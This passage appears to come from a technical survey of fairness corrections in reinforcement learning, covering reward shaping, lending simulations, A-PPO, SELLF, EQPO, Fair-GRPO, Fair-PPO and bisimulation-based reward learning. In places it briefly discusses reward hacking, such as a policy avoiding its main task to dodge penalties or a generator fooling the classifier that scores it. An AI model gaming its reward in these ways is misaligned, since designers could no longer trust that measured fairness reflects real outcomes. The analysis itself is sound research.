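Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with a potential that kept changing. A system had to learn a route through a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, and each state it entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the system still learned the shortest route, even when the random potentials tended to draw it away from the goal. Both kinds of random potential slowed its learning. Earlier researchers had believed that a system could not settle on a policy until its reward stopped changing.

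The guarantee is weaker when several learners train together. Shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no learner gains by switching alone, but it can affect which equilibrium the learners reach. In a coordination game with two learners, Devlin and Kudenko found that the learners reached the best joint policy in fewer than 10% of cases without shaping, and more often with random shaping.

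*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes further limits on the theorem. If the potential follows a timetable, the theorem applies once time is added to the state. If the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or current policy, the state would have to include the learner itself, and a proof about that larger process does not carry over to the original one. A potential that tracked the current policy's disparity would have this problem.

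Stored experience can also break the cancellation. DQN keeps past transitions and learns from them repeatedly. Suppose it stored a transition when the potential was 4 everywhere, so the shaping term was 0.99 × 4 − 4 = −0.04. If the potential later rises to 6 and the software updates only the arrival term, the shaping term for that transition becomes 0.99 × 6 − 4 = 1.94. Actions the system tried mostly before the update would then look better than they are. Bahrpeyma notes that recalculating both terms with the current potential restores the structure of a fixed potential, at least until the next update.

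### Equal returns without a changed decision

A potential can depend on group membership, as it can on any other feature of the state. Suppose a decision-maker deals with the same person repeatedly, so the group g stays constant, and let the potential be Φ(s, g). Shaping then lowers each group's return by that group's starting potential, Φ(s₀, g), so the designer can choose these potentials to make the shaped returns equal.

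In the example below, the best action is worth 10 for a member of group 1 and 6 for a member of group 2. The designer sets the potential to 4 for group 1 and 0 for group 2.

| | Accept, original | Refuse, original | Accept, corrected | Refuse, corrected | Decision before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 | Accept |
| Group 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | Refuse |

The best corrected return is 6 in both groups, so the return gap in the corrected reward is zero. The decision-maker still accepts the member of group 1 and refuses the member of group 2, because the correction only subtracts 0.04 from the reward for every decision about group 1. With γ at 0.99, these subtractions add up to a discounted total of 4 over an infinite series of decisions.

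In the lending simulation, the applicant's group can change from one step to the next. The terms still cancel if the arrival term uses the next applicant's group.

In the lending simulation, a flat bonus for each applicant from one group, paid whatever the decision, also leaves the best policy unchanged. The episode has a fixed length and the bank's decisions do not affect who applies, so the bank collects the same bonuses whatever it does. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). They warn that the constant can change the best policy if some actions end the episode sooner than others.

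If decisions did affect who applied, a flat bonus could change them. Suppose a refused applicant never came back, while an accepted one applied once more at the next step. With a bonus of 0.24 per application, a loan at score 2 would lose 0.2 on average but gain almost 0.24 from the extra application, so the bank would grant it. To change decisions, a correction must change the reward by different amounts for different actions, either directly or through their consequences.

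Equal corrected returns are therefore not evidence of equal treatment. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues learn their correction from data. It takes the action as an input, so it can change decisions, but only measures such as recall can show whether it has.

### A bonus that changes decisions

If the bank in the seven-score simulation earns an extra 0.3 each time it approves an applicant from the disadvantaged group, the expected reward for a loan to such an applicant with repayment probability p is 2p − 1 + 0.3. The bank approves the loan when this is above zero.

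| Score | Original expected reward | Corrected expected reward | Decision with the bonus | Expected change in score if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | Refuse | +0.3 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | Approve | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.3 | Approve | 0 |
| 4 | +0.2 | +0.5 | Approve | +0.2 |

The bonus changes the decision at score 2 but not at score 1, and it breaks the tie at score 3. Later applications have too little weight in this simulation to change these decisions. A bonus below 0.2 would have affected only the decision at score 3, and one above 0.4 would have led to approval for everyone in the group.

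The table compares the results of the two kinds of bonus after everyone in the invented population from the lending example has applied once. In that population, 80 of the 100 people in group 2 have a score of 2. The flat bonus is 0.24, the amount that equalises the corrected returns.

| | No correction | 0.24 per applicant from group 2 | 0.3 per loan to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to group 2 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
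| Recall, group 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Recall, group 2 | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Return gap per person, original reward | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Return gap per person, corrected reward | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average score of group 2 afterwards | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
| Credit gap afterwards | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.20 |

The flat bonus is the best of the three options by the corrected return gap, although it gives nobody a loan. The bonus for approvals gives a loan to every member of group 2 who would repay, but it widens the gap in the bank's profit and leaves the group's average score lower than under the bank's original policy.

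The corrected return gap also depends on an arbitrary choice between a bonus and a penalty. A designer could subtract 0.3 from the bank's reward for refusing a member of group 2 instead of adding 0.3 for approving one. Either change raises the reward for approving relative to refusing by 0.3, so every decision would be the same. But with the penalty, the average corrected return for group 2 would be −0.08 instead of 0.22, and the gap would be 0.40 instead of 0.10.

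The fall in scores is a small example of delayed impact, and it affects access to later loans. Of the 80 people with a score of 2 who get a loan, 48 are expected to default and drop to 1, where they stay because the bank refuses them even with the bonus. The other 32 rise to 3 and can borrow again. If people could keep applying indefinitely, about 18% of the 80 would reach the top score before falling to the bottom one. Without the bonus, all 80 would have stayed at 2 and never received a loan.

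A correction based on changes in scores would lead to different decisions. Suppose the bank's reward rises by 1.5 for each point that a member of group 2 gains and falls by 1.5 for each point lost. A loan at score 1 is then worth −0.4 + 1.5 × 0.3 = +0.05, and a loan at score 2 is worth −0.2 − 1.5 × 0.2 = −0.5. The bank would approve applicants at score 1 and refuse those at score 2, the reverse of its decisions under the 0.3 bonus. This happens because score 1 is the lowest in the simulation, so borrowers there cannot lose points by defaulting.

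## Rewards and penalties fixed in advance

Each bonus in the examples above is based on a single loan. Most published corrections penalise a disparity measured over many decisions, or give extra weight to people from small groups. The designer chooses the formula and its weights before training starts, but the size of the correction can change during training as the measured disparity rises or falls.

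### A penalty in the reward or in the advantage

Yu and colleagues compared two places to put the same kind of penalty. Let Δ be the current disparity between groups and ω the largest disparity the designer will tolerate. Their first method, R-PPO, subtracts any excess from the reward:

corrected reward = r − α max(0, Δ − ω)

Here the correction weight α stays fixed, although other methods adjust it during training as a multiplier. With α at 2 and a limit of 0.1, a recall gap of 0.3 reduces the bank's reward by 0.4 at every step. Unmodified PPO then trains on the corrected reward. Its critic learns to predict future penalties, so PPO can learn to avoid a decision that widens the gap many steps later.

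Their second method, A-PPO, trains the critic on the original reward and changes the advantage:

corrected advantage = β₀A + β₁ min(0, ω − Δₜ) + β₂ min(0, Δₜ − Δₜ₊₁)

While the disparity is above the limit, the β₁ term penalises every action, and the β₂ term adds a further penalty if the disparity grows immediately after the action. Yu and colleagues borrowed the idea from control theory, where engineers use similar conditions to show that a system will settle into a stable state.

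The β₁ term has less influence than its size suggests because it is the same for every action in a given state. Suppose the recall gap is 0.30, the limit is 0.10, and β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5. Approving an applicant would lower the gap to 0.28, and refusing would raise it to 0.32. The β₁ term subtracts 0.10 from the advantage of both actions. The β₂ term subtracts 0.01 from the advantage of refusing and nothing from that of approving, so the correction favours approval by only 0.01. Like the flat bonus per applicant, an equal penalty on every action does not change a plain policy update on average. PPO's clipping and limited batches make the cancellation imperfect, but the term still doesn't reliably favour either action.

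The β₂ term distinguishes between actions, but it accounts for their effects only one step ahead. It does not penalize a decision that widens the gap ten steps later, whereas R-PPO's critic can learn the connection.

### Three simulated tests

Yu and colleagues compared both methods with PPO trained only on the original reward and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which maximises reward subject to a limit on the expected disparity.

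In the first task, an inspector divides six units of attention among five sites where incidents occur at random. A site's incident rate rises by 0.1 when it gets no attention and falls by 0.1 for each unit it gets. The reward is 1 for each incident found, minus 0.25 for each one missed. The groups compared are the sites rather than demographic groups, and the disparity is the largest difference between any two sites in the share of incidents found. R-PPO and A-PPO did about equally well, and both were fairer than plain PPO.

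The researchers then doubled the number of sites to ten, so the inspector could no longer attend to all of them. A-PPO earned clearly more reward than R-PPO and was also fairer. A hand-written rule that assigned attention to the sites where an incident seemed most likely had worked tolerably with five sites, but with ten, incident rates rose out of control. CPO matched A-PPO's fairness in this harder task and earned more reward early in the episode, but PPO trained two to three times as fast.

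A-PPO scored higher than R-PPO even though the score included the fairness penalty. This is surprising because R-PPO was trained on the same kind of score. R-PPO probably failed to find the best policy for its own reward, possibly because a penalty that depends on a long history of decisions is hard for a critic to predict.

The second task was lending with seven credit scores, and disparity was measured by the recall gap. A-PPO again did best among the PPO methods, but by a smaller margin. Both penalised versions made more profit than plain PPO, even though plain PPO was trained to maximise profit. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of loans they granted. Loans at the break-even score may explain part of the extra profit, because they cost the bank nothing on average and some of the borrowers become profitable customers. CPO was among the fairest methods but did not make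 a profit.

In the third task, the system gave out one vaccine at a time in a small social network while a disease spread. The disparity was the difference between two communities in vaccinations per new infection. A-PPO and R-PPO were equally fair and earned nearly the same reward, with R-PPO slightly ahead. Plain PPO's disparity kept growing throughout the episode. Across all four settings, A-PPO won clearly in one, won narrowly in another, and tied in two. It has since served as a baseline for newer methods, including the one by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues.

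### Does moving the penalty solve the problem of weights?

Yu and colleagues object to penalties in the reward because someone has to choose the correction weight, and others can fairly ask why a given reduction in disparity should be worth that much profit. They also warn of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, it might collect small, safe rewards and never attempt its main task because the attempt could trigger a penalty.

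A-PPO does not remove the first problem, since it has more weights to choose than R-PPO:

| Task | R-PPO's correction weight α | A-PPO's weights β₀, β₁, β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10 | 0.05, 0.32, 0.63 |
| Lending | 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Vaccination | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.15, 0.25 |

Both methods also need a limit ω. The researchers rescaled A-PPO's terms to a common range in the lending and vaccination tasks, which makes its weights easier to interpret there, but they still had to decide how much fairness should count. They report only one set of weights for each method and task, so readers can't separate the effect of moving the penalty from the effect of changing its strength.

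None of the three tests measured reward hacking. A-PPO may reduce one form of it, because expected penalties do not build up in the return and the policy gains less by avoiding situations that might lead to them. But A-PPO and R-PPO use the same measure of disparity, so a policy that can lower the measured disparity without treating the groups more equally can avoid either penalty. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only be as fair as the chosen measure.

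### A penalty that can't see refused applicants

Outside a simulation, a bank can't know whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* examines what happens when the system calculates the disparity only from people it has accepted. This doesn't work for equal recall. Recall among accepted applicants is always 100%, so the measured gap is always zero and the penalty never applies.

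The study tested this in its ten-score lending simulation, where a repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default loses 0.8. Each bank started with 1,000 units of money.

| Method | True recall gap | Final money |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| A-PPO, accepted applicants only | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| A-PPO, true outcomes for everyone | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

Without information about refused applicants, A-PPO behaved almost exactly like PPO with no penalty. With that information, it nearly closed the gap but lost about three-quarters of the profit.

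The study's method, SELLF, trains a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. It fills in the missing outcomes with these predictions and subtracts β₁ max(0, |Δ̃| − ω/2) from the advantage, where Δ̃ is the disparity calculated from the completed data. The limit on |Δ̃| is ω/2, half the usual size, to allow for prediction errors. For two of the study's three fairness measures, the true disparity stays within ω if the estimated disparity is at most ω/2 and prediction errors change it by at most ω/2. The third measure, equal recall, requires a stricter condition.

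The predictions are least reliable for the kinds of people the bank has rarely accepted. SELLF therefore adds a second penalty, with weight β₂, that is larger the less refused applicants resemble those the bank has accepted. This makes the bank approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse and learn from whether they repay. Defaults on these loans harm the borrowers as well as the bank.

To see how strong this second penalty should be, the researchers kept β₁ at 5 and tried five values of β₂ from 0 to 0.2. They measured fairness by how often the bank's decision matched whether the applicant would repay. When β₂ was below 0.1, the difference between the estimated and true disparity grew early in training and remained above 0.01. Setting β₂ to 0.1 gave the lowest true disparity. Setting it to 0.2 kept the estimates accurate but gave the highest true disparity, because the bank approved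 too many people, and approving nearly everyone is correct more often for the group with more creditworthy members.

The results were less clear outside lending. In a bail simulation, A-PPO with access to all the true outcomes beat plain PPO on fairness only after the researchers increased the penalty weight. In a school admissions simulation, no method met the limit of 0.05, and the best reached 0.12.

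### Rewards scaled by the size of a group

Another approach is to weight the reward for each person by the size of that person's group, which avoids measuring a disparity during training. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, used this method to screen emergency patients for COVID-19 in English hospitals. The system classified each patient as infected or uninfected from blood tests and vital signs. Its reward had two parts:

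- for a correct classification, +w(ethnic group)
- for a wrong classification, −w(infection status)

The weight of a category c with N_c patients is its reciprocal, scaled by the reciprocals of all the categories of the same kind:

w(c) = (1/N_c) / √(1/N₁² + 1/N₂² + …)

A correct answer about someone from an ethnic group a tenth as large as another receives ten times the reward. The Oxford data used to develop the system contained 2,083 infected and 16,604 uninfected patients. Under this formula, the penalty is 0.99 for a missed infection and 0.12 for a false alarm.

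This reward does not directly penalise unequal treatment, and it could even encourage it. If later rewards are ignored, the best policy flags a patient when the chance of infection is above

(w + 0.12) / (2w + 1.12)

where w is the weight of the patient's ethnic group. The threshold is about 11% for a very large group, whose weight is close to 0, and about 36% for a very small group, whose weight is close to 1. A system that knew patients' ethnicity would therefore have a reason to miss more infections in small groups. Yang and colleagues' system could not set separate thresholds directly, because ethnicity was not among its inputs. The weights mainly gave patients from small groups more influence on what the network learned.

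After training the system in Oxford, the researchers set a cut-off intended to detect 90% of infections and tested the system at three other hospital trusts. They measured fairness by the standard deviation of the true-positive rate across ethnic groups, where 0 means the system detects the same share of infections in every group. Specificity is the share of uninfected patients the system correctly clears.

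| Trust | Spread, weighted by ethnicity | Spread, no ethnic weighting | Spread, ordinary neural network | Specificity, weighted by ethnicity | Specificity, ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.066 | 51% | 63% |
| Birmingham | 0.057 | 0.155 | 0.069 | 57% | 67% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 69% | 80% |

The weighting made a large difference in Birmingham and almost none in Portsmouth. The Birmingham result looks less impressive next to the ordinary neural network, which had a spread of 0.069 without any fairness correction. Most of the improvement came from reducing a disparity that was unusually large in the unweighted reinforcement learning system. Chance could also explain some of the differences, because the published margins of error imply that Birmingham had only about 350 infected patients and Bedfordshire about 140, divided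 among several ethnic groups.

The low specificity is a practical problem. In Portsmouth, the weighted system flagged 49% of uninfected patients, compared with 37% for the ordinary network. Yang and colleagues note that false alarms lead to extra tests, higher costs and anxiety. Weighting by hospital instead of ethnicity also gave lower specificity than the ordinary network, but it reduced the spread between hospitals from 0.035 to 0.010.

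The task is barely sequential. Patients appear in a shuffled order, and classifying one has no effect on who comes next or on anyone's health. The researchers linked the decisions artificially by ending a training episode whenever the system missed an infection, so it lost any later rewards. But they set the discount factor γ to 0.1, so a reward two steps ahead counted for only 1% as much as an immediate one. The results therefore provide little evidence about fairness when decisions change people's circumstances.

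### When "group" means a batch of answers

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a relative of PPO that developers use to train language models. It has no critic. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the batch) / standard deviation in the batch

The "group" in the name is this batch of answers and has nothing to do with demographics.

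This calculation cancels many corrections that depend on the patient's demographic group. Suppose a model gives four answers about one patient and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Adding 0.5 to every reward or doubling every reward leaves these advantages unchanged. Yang and colleagues' two-part reward would also leave them unchanged, because all four answers concern the same patient and can still receive only two possible rewards.

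Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, avoid the problem by applying the group weight after this step. They divide each advantage by T(domain) × T(demographic group), where the domain is the source of the medical data and

T = √(number of samples) × average reward

EQPO gives more influence on training to answers about patients from small groups, or from groups for which the model performs badly. If one group is a hundred times larger than another and the model is equally accurate for both, the small group's share of the influence rises from about 1% to 9%. When patient records lack demographic labels, EQPO can infer groups from patterns in the rewards.

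Dai and colleagues trained models to diagnose disease from medical images in seven public data sets, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table compares plain GRPO with EQPO using patients' recorded age and sex. F1 combines recall and precision (the share of positive diagnoses that are correct) into a score from 0 to 1.

| | QoQ-Med3-8B, GRPO | QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO | MedGemma-4B, GRPO | MedGemma-4B, EQPO |
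|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 76.6 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
| Largest gap in accuracy (points) | 10.1 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Largest gap in F1 | 0.092 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Gap in recall | 10.4 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Gap in precision | 16.6 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 11.7 |

EQPO raised accuracy for both models, so its fairness gains did not come from making the models worse overall. But it did not improve fairness on every measure. For QoQ-Med3, the recall gap fell by almost half while the precision gap grew by a third. For MedGemma, the precision gap fell by almost half and the recall gap barely changed.

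EQPO also can't help with the cases that are hardest for the model. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, all the rewards are zero and so are the advantages. Dai and colleagues identify this as a reason GRPO neglects difficult cases from minority groups, but multiplying a zero advantage by a larger weight still gives zero. EQPO can give a case more influence only if at least one answer in the batch is correct.

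### A reward for balanced images

In image generation, a batch of outputs can have a demographic composition of its own. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, trained image generators to show a more even mix of people when a prompt does not specify who should appear. Their method, Fair-GRPO, generates N images from one prompt and uses a classifier to label the gender, age and race of the person in each. An image in category k receives the reward

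log((N − N_k) / N_k)

where N_k is the number of images in that category. If 18 of 24 images show women, each of those images receives −1.10 and each image of a man receives +1.10. At 12 of each, the reward is zero, so the pressure stops once the batch is balanced. For attributes with more than two categories, the method subtracts the average across categories so that the balance point is still zero. It then limits each reward to between −5 and 5 and adds the rewards for the three attributes, using weights the designer chooses.

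The correction avoids the cancellation in GRPO because images from the same prompt can receive different rewards. A second penalty discourages the generator from drifting far from its original behaviour, which protects image quality.

Chen and colleagues measured fairness with an index from 0 to 1 that combines diversity for neutral prompts, such as a request for a photo of a person, with diversity for prompts containing words that tend to trigger stereotypes, such as "professional" or "aggressive". For the stereotype prompts, the index uses nearly the worst result. The index rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.66 to 0.79 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training used only neutral prompts, so the improvement carried over to the stereotype prompts.

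With Stable Diffusion 3.5, rewarding gender balance alone raised the index to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for age and 0.59 for race. Rewarding all three gave the best result. The match between images and prompts improved slightly, while a score for visual appeal fell from 5.79 to 5.76.

The researchers checked for reward hacking by testing whether the fairness index rose along with the training reward, and it did on prompts outside the training set. This is useful evidence, but the same classifier supplied both the reward and the index. In a separate test, it labelled all three attributes correctly for 90% of images. If the generator had learned to produce images that the classifier mislabels, both numbers could have risen without an improvement in balance.

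### Smaller gaps and smaller rewards

Fair-PPO subtracts a penalty from PPO's whole objective, not from the reward for each action. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, designed it for simulations in which many learners act at once. In the published version of the work, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the penalty for unequal average rewards as

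w₁ |G₁ − G₂| + w₂ |V₁ − V₂|

where G₁ and G₂ are the average total rewards of the two groups in the last episode, and V₁ and V₂ are the critics' average estimates of their future rewards. The first term addresses past disparities, and the second is meant to prevent future ones.

The formula does not make clear how the penalty changes decisions. PPO updates the network by calculating how small changes to it would affect the objective. The first term uses the total rewards from finished episodes, which are fixed numbers, so taken literally it gives PPO no direction in which to change the policy. The second term does, but the network can reduce it by making the critics' estimates more equal without making the groups' rewards more equal. Yet policies trained with the first term alone behaved differently from those trained with plain PPO, so either the software uses the term in a way the formula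 doesn't show, or results vary greatly between training runs.

The 2025 experiments used a game in which learners plant, ripen and eat berries. Half of them can move every turn, and the rest only every second turn, to represent an impairment. Fair-PPO reduced the difference in average rewards by up to 50–60%, but the table shows that both groups' rewards fell sharply.

| Weights w₁, w₂ | Change in reward, unimpaired learners | Change in reward, impaired learners |
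|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25 | −56% | −53% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −52% | −50% |
| 1, 1 | −47% | −47% |
| 0.25, 0.25 | −45% | −44% |

La Malfa and colleagues present the similar losses as evidence that Fair-PPO does not single out one group. But the losses also explain most of the fall in disparity. If everyone's reward falls by 47%, the difference between the groups also falls by 47%, even though the impaired learners are no better off relative to the others. In the fairest setting, the ratio of impaired to unimpaired rewards improved by only about 7%. This is an extreme form of levelling down, because the disadvantaged group also lost about half of its reward.

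Larger weights did not reliably produce fairer policies. The lowest disparity came from weights of 0 and 0.25, and some other combinations did no better than plain PPO. A designer therefore could not start with a small penalty and increase it until the gap was acceptable.

The 2026 version added a hospital simulation in which 300 patients arrive each day and some need help moving around. La Malfa and colleagues trained three systems to assign escorts, choose wards and move doctors. Plain PPO treated 106 patients a day with a disparity of 6.83. The fairest version of Fair-PPO lowered the disparity to 5.31 but treated only 69 patients. Another combination of weights lowered it to 6.62 while treating almost as many patients as plain PPO, and a third raised it to 6.98. SOTO, an existing method that trains each learner on both its own reward and the other learners' rewards, treated 240 patients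 with a disparity of 9.10. Many hospitals would probably prefer SOTO to plain PPO because it treats more than twice as many patients, even though its disparity is somewhat larger.

### Keeping the objectives separate

These results support Yu and colleagues' complaint that fixed weights are hard to justify. One response is to state each goal separately instead of relying only on a penalty on the gap. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, use three reward signals for lending: the lender's benefit, the groups' level of qualification (roughly, creditworthiness), and the difference in qualification between the groups. They show that with suitable settings their method respects a "no-harm" principle by not lowering any group's qualification to achieve equality.

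A simplified calculation shows how the settings can matter. Let q₁ and q₂ be the groups' average qualifications, with q₁ the higher, and suppose the fairness part of the reward is

u(q₁ + q₂) − v(q₁ − q₂)

Lowering q₁ by one point reduces the reward by u and raises it by v, so harming the better-off group increases the reward only if v is greater than u. Any choice of weights with u above v removes the incentive to level down. The designer still has to use judgement to choose the weights, but other people can now see what that choice means and examine it.

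Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, study a family of problems that includes maximising the reward of whichever group receives least. This goal avoids levelling down and doesn't require deciding how much profit to give up to narrow a gap. Their algorithms can handle very large numbers of overlapping groups, such as every combination of race, sex and age. But giving full priority to the worst-off group is a strong ethical position, because it could justify a large loss to everyone else for a tiny gain to that group.

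A third option is to choose the trade-off between performance and fairness after training. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) argue that people can rarely say in advance how much performance they would give up for fairness. Their framework treats performance and each measure of fairness as separate objectives and learns several policies with different trade-offs. The people responsible can then compare the policies and choose one. Each fairness score is the negative of the absolute difference in treatment, such as the difference between two groups' hiring rates, so the best possible score is 0.

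Cimpean and colleagues tested the framework in simulations of hiring and credit card fraud detection and found fairer policies that performed only slightly worse. They also found that treating groups equally did not guarantee similar treatment for similar individuals, or the reverse, so a penalty for only one kind of unfairness could have missed the other.

Someone still has to pick a policy, but they can see the trade-offs of each option first. The comparison depends on accurate measurements. An employer can observe how well someone performs only after hiring them, so a score for equal recall in hiring lacks performance data on rejected applicants. The lending penalty had the same problem because it ignored refused applicants.

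## Learning a reward correction that depends on group membership

With the fixed corrections, someone has to write down a formula before training starts. The Bisimulator replaces the formula with a neural network that learns how much to add to the reward for each decision. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues train the policy on

corrected reward(s, a, g) = original reward(s, a) + α × correction(s, a, g)

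The correction can take a different value for every combination of state, action and group. In lending, the learned correction could add a bonus for approving low scorers in group 2, or a penalty for refusing them. The designer still chooses the correction weight α, which was 5 in the experiments with PPO and 1.5 in those with DQN.

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues train the network to find the correction that makes the two groups' situations as interchangeable as possible. They took this goal from bisimulation, a way of judging whether two situations are interchangeable.

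### How far apart two states are

Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent computer systems, where it describes systems that an outside observer could not tell apart. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives the definition for decision processes. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states.

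This definition is brittle, because a tiny difference in one probability is enough to make two states count as different. Researchers therefore use a distance, the bisimulation metric:

d(s, t) = the largest value, over all actions a, of |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(next states from s, next states from t)

W is the earth mover's distance, which is also used to define the credit gap. The cost of moving probability from one state to another is d, so d is defined in terms of itself. To calculate it, one starts with d at zero everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

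Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 at every step, state B always gives 0, and state C gives 0 once and then leads to A. With γ = 0.9, the distance between A and B is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The distance between A and C is 1, because their rewards differ only at the first step.

Taking the largest value over all actions makes the metric pessimistic. One action that no sensible policy would choose can put two equally valuable states far apart. Castro therefore proposed a version that averages over the actions of a particular policy π:

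d(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ W(next states from s under π, next states from t under π)

where R^π(s) is the average reward in state s under that policy. This policy-dependent metric limits how much the values of two states can differ:

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof applies the same step repeatedly. A state's value is its average reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The difference between two states' average rewards is the first term of the metric. If the values of any two next states differ by at most the distance between them, the average next-state values differ by at most W, the second term.

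The reverse does not hold, because states with equal values can be far apart. If one state gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, and another gives nothing now and 1/γ at the next step, both have value 1 but the distance between them is 2. A method that minimises the distance therefore has to match the timing of rewards as well as the returns.

### From states to groups

Most researchers in this area keep the reward fixed and use bisimulation to simplify what a system perceives. For example, a robot pouring coffee should ignore the colour of the walls, so its software learns similar internal descriptions for states that differ only in wall colour. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues instead adjust the reward until people from different groups are close together, as measured by bisimulation.

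They treat a person's state and group as one combined state, (s, g), so Castro's definition and bound carry over. Their training loss is an average over pairs of people, one from each group, and it has two parts:

reward loss = average of |corrected reward(s₁, a₁, g₁) − corrected reward(s₂, a₂, g₂)|

dynamics loss = average of γ W₂(predicted next state of person 1, predicted next state of person 2)

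W₂ is a relative of the earth mover's distance that penalises long moves more heavily and has a simple formula for bell-shaped distributions.

The correction depends heavily on which people are paired. In the lending simulation, the bank's profit from a decision depends on the person's score, not their group. If the software compared only people with the same score and the same decision, it would find no difference in expected profit and have nothing to correct. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues instead match quartiles, so the software compares someone low in group 1's score distribution with someone equally low in group 2's. This sampling rule implicitly treats group 2's lower starting scores as a disparity to remove rather than a reason for fewer loans, a judgement many people would agree with.

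Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record each person's state and group, the decision, the original reward and the next state.
2. Find the quartiles of each group's states in the batch and match them across groups.
3. Adjust the correction network by gradient descent to lower the reward loss.
4. In the full version, fit a model that predicts the next state, then search for changes to what the system observes that lower the dynamics loss. The search makes random changes and keeps those that help.
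5. Update the policy with ordinary PPO or DQN, using the corrected reward.

Suppose step 2 pairs an approved applicant from group 1 with a score of 4 and an approved applicant from group 2 with a score of 2. The expected profits are 0.2 and −0.2. If α is 5, corrections of −0.04 for the first and +0.04 for the second make both corrected rewards zero. The bank is then indifferent about lending to either of them, whereas before it would have approved the first and refused the second.

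With more than two groups, the software adds up the loss over every pair of groups, which means 45 pairs for ten groups.

### Does a small distance guarantee fairness?

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues present a theorem that minimising the metric leads to nearly equal expected returns, the fairness condition of Satija and colleagues. The proof is a chain:

return gap ≤ average gap in value ≤ average distance ≤ ε

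where ε is an acceptable margin of error. The first two inequalities are sound if the pairs represent both groups properly. The last one lacks a proof. In support of it, the researchers cite Castro's result that a certain estimate of the metric converges to its true value. But that estimate starts at zero and rises until it matches the true distance, which may be large. Castro also proved the result only for processes in which each action has one certain outcome, unlike a loan. What remains is a conditional statement: if training makes the distance small, the returns will be close.

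Sometimes no policy can bring the groups' returns close together. In *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe two states with no route between them. Every action earns the same positive reward in one state and nothing in the other. If group 1 starts in the state with the reward and group 2 in the other, the return gap is the same under every policy. The Bisimulator could still bring its loss to zero by subtracting that reward from group 1's, which would make the corrected returns equal without changing either group's situation.

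The theorem's main weakness is that its bound applies to whichever reward the metric uses, which in this method is the corrected reward. The bound therefore limits the gap between groups in corrected returns, but a group-dependent potential can also close that gap without changing any decisions.

The following example shows how little we can infer from a zero loss. Everyone in group 1 has a score of 5, so approval earns the bank 0.4 on average, and everyone in group 2 has a score of 2, so approval loses 0.2 on average. The example ignores later applications. The table gives the average corrected reward after the bank adopts its best policy.

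| Amount added to the reward | Corrected reward, group 1 | Corrected reward, group 2 | Decision for group 1 | Decision for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.4 for any decision about group 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.6 for approving group 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Approve | Approve |
| −0.8 for approving group 1 | 0 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Minus the original reward | 0 | 0 | Either | Either |

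The last four corrections all make the average corrected rewards equal, so the reward loss is the same for each. One leaves every decision unchanged, one extends loans to group 2, one takes loans away from group 1, and one removes any reason to prefer one decision to another.

The correction in the last row resembles a known failure of bisimulation methods. In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) showed that if a policy earns the same reward in every state, the policy-dependent metric is zero everywhere, even if the states differ in other ways. They call this collapse, because a system that relies on the metric then treats all states as the same. Collapse can happen early in training when rewards are rare. They also found the opposite failure, explosion, in which a learned model predicts states outside the real range and the distances grow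 without limit.

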